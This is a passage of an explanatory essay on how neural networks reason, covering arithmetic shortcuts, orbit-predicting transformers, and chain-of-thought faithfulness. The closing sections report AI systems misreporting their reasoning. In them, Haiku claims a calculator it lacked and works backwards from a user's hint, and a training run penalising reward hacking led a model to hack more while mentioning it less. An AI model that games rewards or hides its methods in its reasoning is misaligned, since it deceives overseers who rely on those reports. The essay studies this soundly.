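Patching showed that the network worked step by step. The researchers changed numbers early in a problem, sometimes keeping an intermediate result the same. For example, "a=4+6, d=a+5" and "a=4+1, d=a+10" both make *d* equal to 15. Patching between two such problems had much less effect once the network had computed *d*, as we would expect if later steps use only the result. In another test, the researchers stopped each token from attending to earlier steps, and the network could no longer solve the problems.

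The team then trained the network on the same problems with the steps shuffled. Its accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%, even when the test problems had their steps in order. The errors depended on how many variables came after a minus sign. The table shows accuracy when the steps were in order.

| Steps | No variables subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
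| 3 | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
| 4 | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
| 5 | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Guessing would be right about 4% of the time (1 in 23), so the network had essentially no method for five-step problems with two or more subtracted variables.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut in which the network combines the numbers using the signs written in front of them. For "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b", this gives the correct answer, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If the middle step is "b=3−a" instead, the correct answer is 4 + 3 − (6 + 2) = −1, or 22 modulo 23. The shortcut gives 4 + 3 − 6 + 2 = 3, because it applies the minus sign to the 6 but not to the 2.

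When no variable follows a minus sign, the shortcut gives the right answer whatever order the steps come in. In training, a quarter of the steps after the first subtracted a variable. The shortcut therefore solves about 0.75² ≈ 56% of three-step problems and 0.75⁴ ≈ 32% of five-step ones, so learning it can lower the training loss considerably.

An inability to put the shuffled steps in order probably doesn't explain the network's failure. If it did, the network should also have failed when no variables were subtracted, and the order of the steps in the test problem should have mattered more. Five-step accuracy was 43% with the steps in order, 38% in reverse and 37% at random.

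Lin and colleagues consider what the network trained on ordered steps learned to be a shortcut too. Each variable it needs is always the result of the previous step, so it can ignore the variables' names and apply each operation to the latest result. It learned to calculate in steps without having to learn to look up a variable.

Larger language models showed the same pattern on three-step problems. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two, regardless of step order. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, which the number of steps can't explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B also did much worse as more variables were subtracted. These models are from 2024, and the team tested only their answers, so they may have failed for other reasons.

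### Valid conclusions by coincidence

If a model solves some problems by a shortcut, its right answers to other problems may not come from deduction either. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, argue that base models, which have only learned to predict text, reach valid conclusions by coincidence. These models produce likely continuations, which may be wrong. Good textbooks, for example, include wrong answers to explain common mistakes.

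They show how this could work using two circuits found in language models. One completes sentences like the one about Mary and John by choosing the name that has appeared only once. The other is the induction circuit. Suppose a model had only these two circuits and read "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,".

1. "Ann" has appeared twice and "Sam" once, so the first circuit chooses "Sam".
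2. "Made dinner" followed "Sam" earlier, so the induction circuit adds "made dinner".

The conclusion is valid, but neither circuit has used the word "if". When the second sentence is "Sam made dinner" instead, the same circuits produce the conclusion that Ann had lunch, which doesn't follow, because Sam might have made dinner anyway.

Chan and colleagues tried 7,600 prompts of each kind on 13 base models with up to 32 billion parameters. Most models usually gave the predicted conclusion for both kinds. A few gave it less often, but their other answers were mostly irrelevant or invalid, such as ones that mixed up who had lunch and who made dinner.

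The experiment shows that correct answers on the valid prompts are poor evidence of deduction. It doesn't show that the models used these two circuits, since nobody intervened on them. A model might also have treated "if" as "if and only if", as people often do in conversation, in which case both conclusions would follow.

The broader argument, that validity must be incidental to a model trained for plausibility, doesn't follow from the training objective alone. Brinkmann's network also learned only to predict the next token, and causal scrubbing shows that on short paths it reaches the answer by chaining the premises. Lin's network does the same when the steps are in order. Chan and colleagues could reply that these networks saw only correct answers in training, so the most plausible continuation was always the correct one, which isn't true of text from the web. The small networks therefore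 show that predicting text can produce deduction, but not that it did so in any particular base model.

Chan and colleagues limit their claim to language models without further training to follow instructions, and they warn against assuming that findings about one kind of model hold for the other. The language models in the other studies had that training, so the evidence from Haiku and Qwen doesn't directly refute their claim. It does show that Haiku and Qwen aren't just combining the two copying circuits. Haiku can't have copied "Austin", because the word isn't in the Dallas prompt, and replacing Texas with California makes it answer with the capital of California. In Chen's example, when A and B are both true, the right answer is "False", which isn't the value of either fact.

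The objection is most damaging to studies that look for a reasoning circuit using only valid arguments. Researchers have searched base models for such a circuit with prompts of the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The answer, C, is also the only letter that appears just once, so a circuit that picks the unrepeated letter would look like one that performs syllogisms. Adding invalid arguments with the same pattern of repetition would help distinguish the two.

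## Predicting planetary orbits without finding the law of gravity

In the deduction tasks, networks worked from given facts to a conclusion. Scientists often work from observations to a law that explains them, which is a form of abduction. Planetary orbits are a good test of whether a network trained on prediction learns such a law, because astronomers could predict orbits long before anyone could explain them.

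In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later showed that such ellipses follow from a force that weakens with the square of the distance.

### Two ways to predict the same path

Kepler described a planet's orbit as an ellipse. The planet's distance from the Sun is *r* = *a*(1 − *e*²)/(1 + *e* cos θ), where *a* is half the ellipse's longest diameter, *e* measures how stretched the ellipse is, and θ is the planet's angle around the Sun, measured from its closest point to the Sun. One can predict the next position by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it.

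Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *G* is a constant. A predictor that uses it needs only the last two positions. If **r**ₜ is the current position of a planet with mass *m*, and **F**ₜ is the force on it, the position after a short time Δ*t* is roughly

**r**ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁ + (**F**ₜ/*m*)Δ*t*².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the Sun. Suppose a planet moves around the Sun in a circle of radius 1, in units where the Sun's pull accelerates it by 1, and Δ*t* is 0.2. Its last two positions were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The pull moves it 0.04 towards the Sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is also the next point on the circle.

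Newton's law and a rule for continuing ellipses predict the same path for one planet orbiting one star, so the training loss can't distinguish between them. They differ on new problems. For example, if the star suddenly lost half its mass, Newton's law implies that a planet on a circular orbit would escape, whereas the ellipse rule predicts that it would stay in orbit.

### Training on ten million solar systems

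In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics. They simulated solar systems with one to ten planets and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each axis into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens.

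It predicted orbits in unfamiliar solar systems with an *R*² above 0.9999. Compared with a baseline that repeated each planet's last position, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several. Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe tests whether a network's generalisations fit a particular theory. It examines how the network learns new tasks, whereas the probes in earlier sections examine the network's activations.

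In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends on its state, which here consists of six numbers: its position and velocity relative to the star, with two numbers each, and the two masses. The probe works as follows:

1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, by adding up the six numbers with random weights.
2. Calculate this quantity at one point in each of 100 trajectories, and fine-tune a copy of the network to predict it.
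3. Record the copy's predictions on new trajectories.
4. Repeat with other invented quantities until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. For many pairs of inputs, measure how far apart the copies' predictions are.
6. Do the same for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the results.

The probe checks which inputs the network treats alike. It doesn't score predictions as right or wrong, because many functions fit 100 examples. If two planets of equal mass orbit identical stars and pass through almost the same point at almost the same velocity, each invented quantity has almost the same value for both. A network that generalises from the state should therefore make similar predictions for them, whichever quantity it has just learned. If it generalised exactly as the oracle does, a graph of the differences between its predictions for pairs of inputs against the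 oracle's differences for the same pairs would be a diagonal line.

The transformer's results were far from the diagonal. It often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, because gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet but that planet is also harder to accelerate. The test may therefore seem unfair, but Vafa and colleagues got nearly the same result when they trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably.

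Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks learn which moves are legal more reliably than they learn the exact board. They took networks trained to predict moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. A network can predict legal moves without distinguishing boards that allow the same ones. Training on moves still helped with some new tasks. After fine-tuning, a transformer first trained to predict moves could tell which player had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

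### The forces it predicted

Vafa and colleagues then tested directly whether the orbit transformer had learned the law of gravity. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. They scaled the forces so that each planet's largest was 1, so the transformer didn't need to know any masses. Its predictions were still poor, although an oracle that looked up the two most similar states among the labelled examples did well.

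Next, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other solar systems. They analysed its predictions with symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. They got a different formula for each of five samples, which they called galaxies. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance. The same method recovered Newton's law every time from the oracle's predictions.

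Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because each "galaxy" was a random selection of points from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If those predictions follow no simple formula, symbolic regression could easily fit a different odd formula to each selection. The failure to recover Newton's law is still informative, because symbolic regression did recover it from the oracle.

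### A poor map of space

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the experiment's design, starting with the bins. A transformer represents each bin by its own vector, which is random before training. The vectors for neighbouring bins are therefore initially as unrelated as those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

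Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to try to read each bin's coordinate from its vector in the network that Vafa's team had published. The *R*² was only about 0.86 on each axis. The vectors captured the rough order of the bins but not the fine detail, so a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds of points. Without accurate coordinates, the network would struggle to calculate distances, which the force depends on.

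To find out what a good map requires, they trained small transformers on waves in one dimension. The part of the coordinate that a linear probe couldn't recover followed the formula

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *D*^(−1.15) × *V*^(1.33),

where *D* is the number of training tokens and *V* is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. With 7,000 bins, the benefit of more data eventually slowed, whereas cutting the number of bins to 128 improved the map dramatically.

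Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker", which seems too strong. The network predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have recovered much of the missing detail, which a linear probe on the input vectors wouldn't detect. Fixing the map also wasn't enough to make the network represent force in their own experiments.

### Ellipses from a long history, forces from a short one

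The simplest way to fix the map is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that dividing them into bins worked better. Liu and colleagues think this is because small errors build up when a network predicts each position from its own earlier predictions. In their tests, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away.

They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target, so the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With moderate noise, networks that used continuous coordinates beat those that used bins at every training set size.

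These experiments used a simpler dataset, with one planet per sequence and the same sun every time. Liu and colleagues varied how many past positions the network could attend to, then used linear probes to look for quantities describing the ellipse and the force. For the ellipse, these were its long and short axes and a vector that gives its orientation and how stretched it is. For the force, they were its strength and its horizontal and vertical components. The table shows the approximate *R*² at the best layer.

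| Positions available | Ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the network represented the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, while with two positions the reverse was true. The representation changed gradually between these two lengths.

All these networks learned from orbits that obey Newton's law, but the length of the history determined which description of an orbit they represented best. As with the functions that can't be told apart between −1 and 1, we can't tell from good predictions which method produced them. The networks with longer histories also predicted more accurately because, according to Liu and colleagues, fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked a network that fits ellipses over one that represents forces.

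### Whether the networks use these quantities

Liu and colleagues' evidence comes entirely from probes, so it shows what the networks represent but not whether they use it. When the sun's mass and the time step never change, a planet's last two positions are enough to work out both the force and the ellipse. Both networks therefore had the information for either method, and the probes measured only how directly the networks encoded it.

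In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained networks to predict the next state of several physical systems, then looked inside them for conserved quantities such as energy. In a system with an inverse-square force, a probe could read the energy from the activations with an *R*² of 0.80. But when they replaced the energy component with its value from a different state, the change in the prediction had almost no correlation with the change in energy (−0.02).

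This matters for the ellipse-fitting network because a planet's energy per unit of mass around a given star depends only on the length of the ellipse's long axis. A network might therefore encode the size of an orbit without using it to predict the next position. Liao and Cao acknowledge that changing a single direction can miss copies of the same information elsewhere, so their test may underestimate how much a network uses a quantity. They also tested different networks, and nobody has run this experiment on Liu's.

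The case for the force network is somewhat stronger. In the formula for the next position, the straight-line part needs only simple arithmetic on the two known positions, so the force is the main thing left to learn. It would be surprising if the network represented the force so precisely without using it, but an intervention could settle the question.

Researchers have better causal evidence for a simpler system, a weight bouncing on a spring. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers to predict its position and velocity. Without friction, the next position is

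*x*′ = *x* cos(ωΔ*t*) + (*v*/ω) sin(ωΔ*t*),

where *x* is the current position, *v* is the velocity and ω depends on the spring and the weight. A similar formula gives the next velocity. The multipliers of *x* and *v* in the two formulas make up a small grid of numbers, known as the matrix exponential, which a network could infer from earlier points.

When the researchers replaced a layer's activations with ones reconstructed from this grid alone, 18 of the 25 transformers still predicted better than a baseline guess. When they changed the time step used to calculate the grid, the predictions shifted roughly as they should. This is good evidence that some of the networks use a known numerical method. The evidence was much weaker when the researchers added friction, so the finding may not extend far beyond the simplest case.

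### Whether the designers supplied the law

An obvious objection to Liu's result is that the researchers already knew the law they wanted the network to find. Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position depends on its current position and velocity, and two successive positions are just enough to estimate both. By limiting the network to two positions, the researchers gave it an important part of the theory.

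The network still had to learn from training that the force points towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. The restriction set only the general form of the law, so a network with the same design could have learned an inverse-cube law from different data.

But the network can't have learned all of Newton's law, because every orbit had the same sun, so the data contained no information about how the force depends on the star's mass. Liu and colleagues also didn't test whether the network could use its representation of force on a new problem. They speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism would generalise to situations far from its training data, but nobody has shown that theirs would pass Vafa's inductive bias probe.

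Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered the law of gravity from orbital data after building Newton's laws of motion into a different kind of neural network. Weaker guidance may not be enough, since *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) reports that steering a simulator with a learned conserved quantity didn't guarantee that its trajectories conserved energy.

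I think the objection limits how far we can credit the network with discovery, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between the networks. Liu's result still shows that a transformer can learn to represent force when the design favours it, so the failure Vafa reported isn't evidence that transformers in general can't.

### What the orbit networks imply about general models

The orbit networks were small and trained only on coordinates. General models learn from text that includes Newton's law and centuries of physics built on it, so they don't have to discover the law to use it.

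By late 2026, the best models could do research-level calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them when it could search the web and run code, and 46 without the web. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then checked with the experts and found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions.

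These problems mostly require a model to adapt known methods, whereas the orbit experiments tested whether a network finds a law in raw data. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test closer to the orbit experiments on three 2025 models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model saw 450 positions of a planet, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the others. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise for themselves that Newton's law applied. Most of their predictions were poor, although they had surely read about the law many times.

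Invented laws are a harder test because a model can't recall them. In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), language models ran experiments in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics. To pass, a model had to predict how particles would move and explain the law in words. The best of 11 models passed in about half the worlds, and the models consistently failed when they had to uncover something hidden, such as an invisible type of particle. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so their scores are probably out of date.

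The one problem that GPT-6 Astra missed in TheoPhysEval also involved working backwards from data. The task was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and none of the five systems tested found one. This is only weak evidence of a general difficulty, because the reference solution stretched the usual meaning of "differential equation" by using fractional derivatives and making the rate of change depend on an earlier value of the curve. Chandra and colleagues concede that the problem may seem unfair. In a separate conversation, Astra guessed that the equation would need both features, but it didn't find the right numbers.

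## Reasoning written out in text: explicit steps, and whether they do the work

The orbit networks had to make each prediction in a single pass. A reasoning model can write thousands of words before it answers, and in that text it may propose a rule, test it on the data and replace it if it fails.

Every token the model writes becomes part of its input. The weights stay fixed and each pass goes through the same number of layers, but a later pass can attend to what an earlier one produced. Suppose a prompt shows that 2 gives 5, 3 gives 10 and 4 gives 17, and the model must find what 5 gives. The model might write "multiply by 3 and subtract 1", which is right for 2 but gives 8 instead of 10 for 3. It might then drop that rule and write "square the number and add 1", which fits all three examples and gives 26 for 5.

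Because the text records the rest of this search, the network only needs to suggest a formula, apply it to a number and detect a mismatch. No single circuit has to carry out the whole search. The inferential mechanism would consist of the network and its text together. Readers can see the evidence and the conclusion in the text, but the answer may not depend on that text.

Developers train models to reason this way by two main methods. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem and is trained to favor those that reach the right answer. In distillation, the model learns to imitate reasoning written by another model. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) describes part of this training as teaching a model to imitate the format of reasoning, but holds that the result is still reasoning. A model can find a correct rule by imitating reasoning steps, but this doesn't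 establish that it can do so reliably.

### Hidden rules in games

Written reasoning doesn't always help with induction. Jin, Zhang and colleagues gave eight models records of games with hidden rules and asked them to state the rules (*Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, NeurIPS 2025).

The games were chess, Texas Hold'em poker, blackjack and a dice game, and each combined normal rules with invented ones. In chess, four kinds of piece moved normally and four followed special rules, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. In poker, five consecutive prime numbers (such as 2, 3, 5, 7 and a jack, which counts as 11) beat three of a kind.

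Four of the models answered directly and four reasoned in writing first. Most models got more than 90% of the normal rules right. On one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while the reasoning models from the same companies scored below 25%. The gaps were similar in the other games.

This comparison has some weaknesses. Each pair consisted of two different models, not one model with reasoning switched on and off. For example, the version of DeepSeek-R1 tested had 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 is many times larger. GPT-4o was one of the models tested, but it also judged whether each answer matched the real rule. All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

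After two and a half minutes of reasoning about the poker game, OpenAI's o3 wrongly concluded that hands without duplicate cards always win. Five consecutive primes never include a duplicate, so this rule fits every hand that won because of the primes. To reject it, o3 needed to look for a hand of five different cards that had lost to three of a kind.

### How errors build up

Jin and colleagues explain the poor results with a simple formula. Let *e* be the gap between the model's current guess and the right answer. After each written step, the gap becomes

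*e*ₖ = (1 − γα)*e*ₖ₋₁ + γε,

where γ is how far the model moves its guess, α is how well the step addresses the problem, and ε is random error. Suppose γ is 0.5, the gap starts at 10 and there is no random error. If every step addresses the problem perfectly (α = 1), the gap shrinks to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. If the steps are irrelevant (α = 0), it stays at 10. If they mislead the model (α = −0.5), it grows to 12.5, then 15.6, then 19.5.

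The paper also presents a theorem that the expected error falls until the reasoning reaches a certain length and then rises. The formula alone doesn't imply this. If every step is equally relevant and equally noisy, each one multiplies the expected squared error by the same factor and adds the same constant, so the error either keeps falling or keeps rising. It can fall and then rise only if later steps are worse than earlier ones. That may well happen in long texts, but it needs separate evidence.

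The researchers then classified the reasoning models' failures by hand. In every game, the most common mistake was doing arithmetic on things that aren't quantities, such as card suits or chess pieces. It caused 40% to 61% of failures, depending on the model and game. The models may have learned this habit from maths problems, which make up much of reasoning models' training.

Better evidence comes from giving the same reasoning models different prompts. The researchers told the models to identify the relevant objects, propose rules and check them against new cases. They also supplied worked examples without arithmetic and limited the output to 1,000 tokens. Together, these changes raised accuracy on three of the special rules in chess and dice by 20–40%. In most games, the reasoning models then did better than the models that answered directly. So writing out steps doesn't inherently damage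 induction, although the researchers had supplied part of the method.

Later work suggests that the problem persists. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) cites a 2026 study that found written reasoning doesn't always improve induction and can make it worse. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, a model tries to discover a rule about groups of three items and must state its hypothesis before proposing each test.

Choosing a good test is a separate skill. Suppose the hidden rule is "three rising numbers", and a model shown 2, 4, 6 proposes "even numbers that rise by two". Testing 1, 2, 3 would distinguish the two rules because only the hidden rule allows it, whereas both allow 8, 10, 12. A reasoner that tests only cases its hypothesis allows may never discover its mistake, however carefully it writes out its steps.

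This may explain why written reasoning helped so much in Filbry and colleagues' protein task, where, unlike in the games, the model didn't have to discover a rule.

### Training on one kind of inference

If deduction, induction and abduction share mechanisms, training a model on one should improve the others. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, tested this with one artificial task for each:

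- **Deduction:** find truth values that satisfy a logical formula.
- **Induction:** predict the next number in a sequence.
- **Abduction:** work backwards through logical rules to find which starting facts would make a goal true.

Two larger "teacher" models wrote out solutions to about 16,000 of these problems. The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to imitate the solutions, one kind of inference at a time. Two teachers, two students and four training methods gave 16 trained models for each kind of inference.

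Training usually improved performance on the task it targeted. Llama's best gains were 56 points on deduction, 46 on induction and 42 on abduction. Qwen, which started higher on at least deduction, gained 12, 10 and 11 points respectively.

Transfer was less reliable. Training on deduction improved induction in 9 of the 16 models and abduction in 9. Training on abduction improved deduction in only 4 and induction in 5. The table shows how well Qwen3-8B did on tasks it was not trained on, after training with the method that generally worked best for it.

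| Trained on | Deduction score | Induction score | Abduction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | – | 73.0% | 34.7% |
| Induction | 89.0% | – | 11.0% |
| Abduction | 74.7% | 62.0% | – |

Before any of this training, the model scored about 80% on deduction. Learning to continue number sequences raised that score by 9 points, while learning abduction lowered it by 5.

The team also tested the models on five sets of problems in ordinary language. The kind of training made little difference to the best average scores. Qwen's were 70.1% after training on deduction, 69.5% after induction and 69.3% after abduction, and Llama's were 58.7%, 57.6% and 56.8%. On detective puzzles, which call for abduction, the models trained on abduction did worst. Qwen scored 38.6% after abduction training and 44.5% after deduction training.

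That result may be due more to the tasks than to abduction itself. The abductive task requires finding facts that would produce a goal, but not judging which explanation is most plausible, which a detective has to do. The deductive task can involve trying values, checking them and going back when they fail, a method that is useful for many kinds of problem. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one task for each kind of inference.

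The Llama teacher's solutions were also often wrong. It scored 33% on deduction, 55% on induction and 16% on abduction, and its wrong solutions stayed in the training data, so most of its deductive and abductive examples probably ended in a wrong answer. Yet both students reached their best average on the ordinary-language problems after imitating this teacher's deductions. They may have learned a useful way to lay out a problem more than they learned valid inference.

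### New mechanisms or better timing

Cao and colleagues studied their models' answers and written reasoning, but not their activations. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues looked inside models to find out what reasoning training adds to a base model (*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, 2025).

They first sorted the sentences a reasoning model writes into 5 to 15 categories, based on its activations. The aim was to separate operations such as checking a result, backtracking and setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that operation when added to its activations. They then combined the two models into a hybrid:

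1. Both models predict the next token, and the hybrid writes it if they agree.
2. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which category of sentence is needed.
3. The base model then predicts the token again with that category's vector added.

The base model's weights never change, so if the hybrid reasons well, the base model probably already had the necessary mechanisms and lacked only the ability to use them at the right time.

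The researchers measured success as (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base), where each term is a score on maths problems. If the base model solves 40% of problems, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid recovers 75% of the gap.

The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average for four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, with vectors added at about 5–12% of tokens. They recovered 11% for four distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

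The first half of this conclusion makes sense because reinforcement learning strengthens text that the model itself has written, so it mainly acts on operations the model already performs at least occasionally. Distillation instead trains a model to imitate text it might never have written.

The 76% figure probably overstates what the base model can do, because the reasoning model continuously helps the hybrid decide when to act. But the hybrids for distilled models got the same help and recovered much less, so the difference between the two groups is informative.

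The evidence that distillation creates new mechanisms is weaker. A low score means that a handful of vectors couldn't reproduce the distilled model's behaviour, which could also happen if distillation had rearranged old mechanisms in a complicated way. The tests used only maths problems, so the results may not apply to finding hidden rules. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), finds that the field has many results about particular models and datasets but no theory that predicts how a reasoning model will behave.

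### Whether the answer depends on the text

A model can write a plausible series of steps and get its answer another way, as Haiku did when it explained how it had added 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues also drew attribution graphs for three problems in which Haiku wrote out steps before answering.

In one example, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed the model calculating the square root of 64, so the written step matched the computation.

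In another case, Haiku needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so Haiku seems to have guessed.

In the last case, Haiku needed the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. (It is about 0.755, if the angle is in radians.) The text appeared to deduce the final answer from the cosine, but inside the model, Haiku had inferred the cosine from the user's answer.

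Interventions supported this account. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved Haiku's answer away from 0.8. When the team changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku changed its steps to arrive at the new one. In the square root problem, it always found the correct root, whatever the user suggested. However, the graphs may have missed some of the computation in the guessing case, and they didn't show why Haiku relied on the user's answer.

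Other researchers have found similar behaviour in other models. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave several families of models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option. The models sometimes switched to that option and justified it without mentioning the hint. Probes could predict this from a model's activations before it wrote any reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) raises the same concern about models trained to reason at length, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

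A model may also reach its answer before writing anything, even without a hint. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, used probes and interventions on activations to show that models trained to follow instructions often do this.

But written reasoning can affect the computation. Chen, Plaat and van Stein recorded features from two small models as they solved maths problems with written steps, then inserted a few of these features into runs without written steps. This significantly raised the probability of the right answer in the model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in the one with 70 million.

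How much the written text matters probably depends on the problem. A model doesn't need it if it can find the answer in one pass. But Gemini 3 Pro barely beat chance on four-step questions without written reasoning, and on questions like these a model needs some way to keep intermediate results. Better scores with written reasoning don't prove that the content of the text matters, because a meaningless list of numbers also helped Gemini on questions with fewer steps.

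Editing the text is a more direct test. Suppose someone changes "square the number and add 1" to "square the number and add 2" before the model answers. If its answer for 5 changes from 26 to 27, the model is using the written rule. This applies the idea of activation patching to words. The test wouldn't reveal how the model came up with the rule, which might involve a hint that the text never mentions.

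### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Developers can sometimes detect reward hacking by reading a model's reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for example by making a faulty program pass its tests without fixing it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking reached the written reasoning. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

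In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change in wording.

The 61% fall measures a change in wording, not in the number of hacks the model discussed openly. The share of hacks it mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative drop of 28%. If the total number of hacks rose by 26%, the number it mentioned fell by about 10%, while the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

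Penalising a model for unfaithful reasoning may not work either. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (*When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, 2026) tried this and found that the written reasoning could look compliant while the answer often didn't depend on it.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning. A model that is good at this could use a method without mentioning it in its reasoning. Cheng reported in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro could still control its written reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet.
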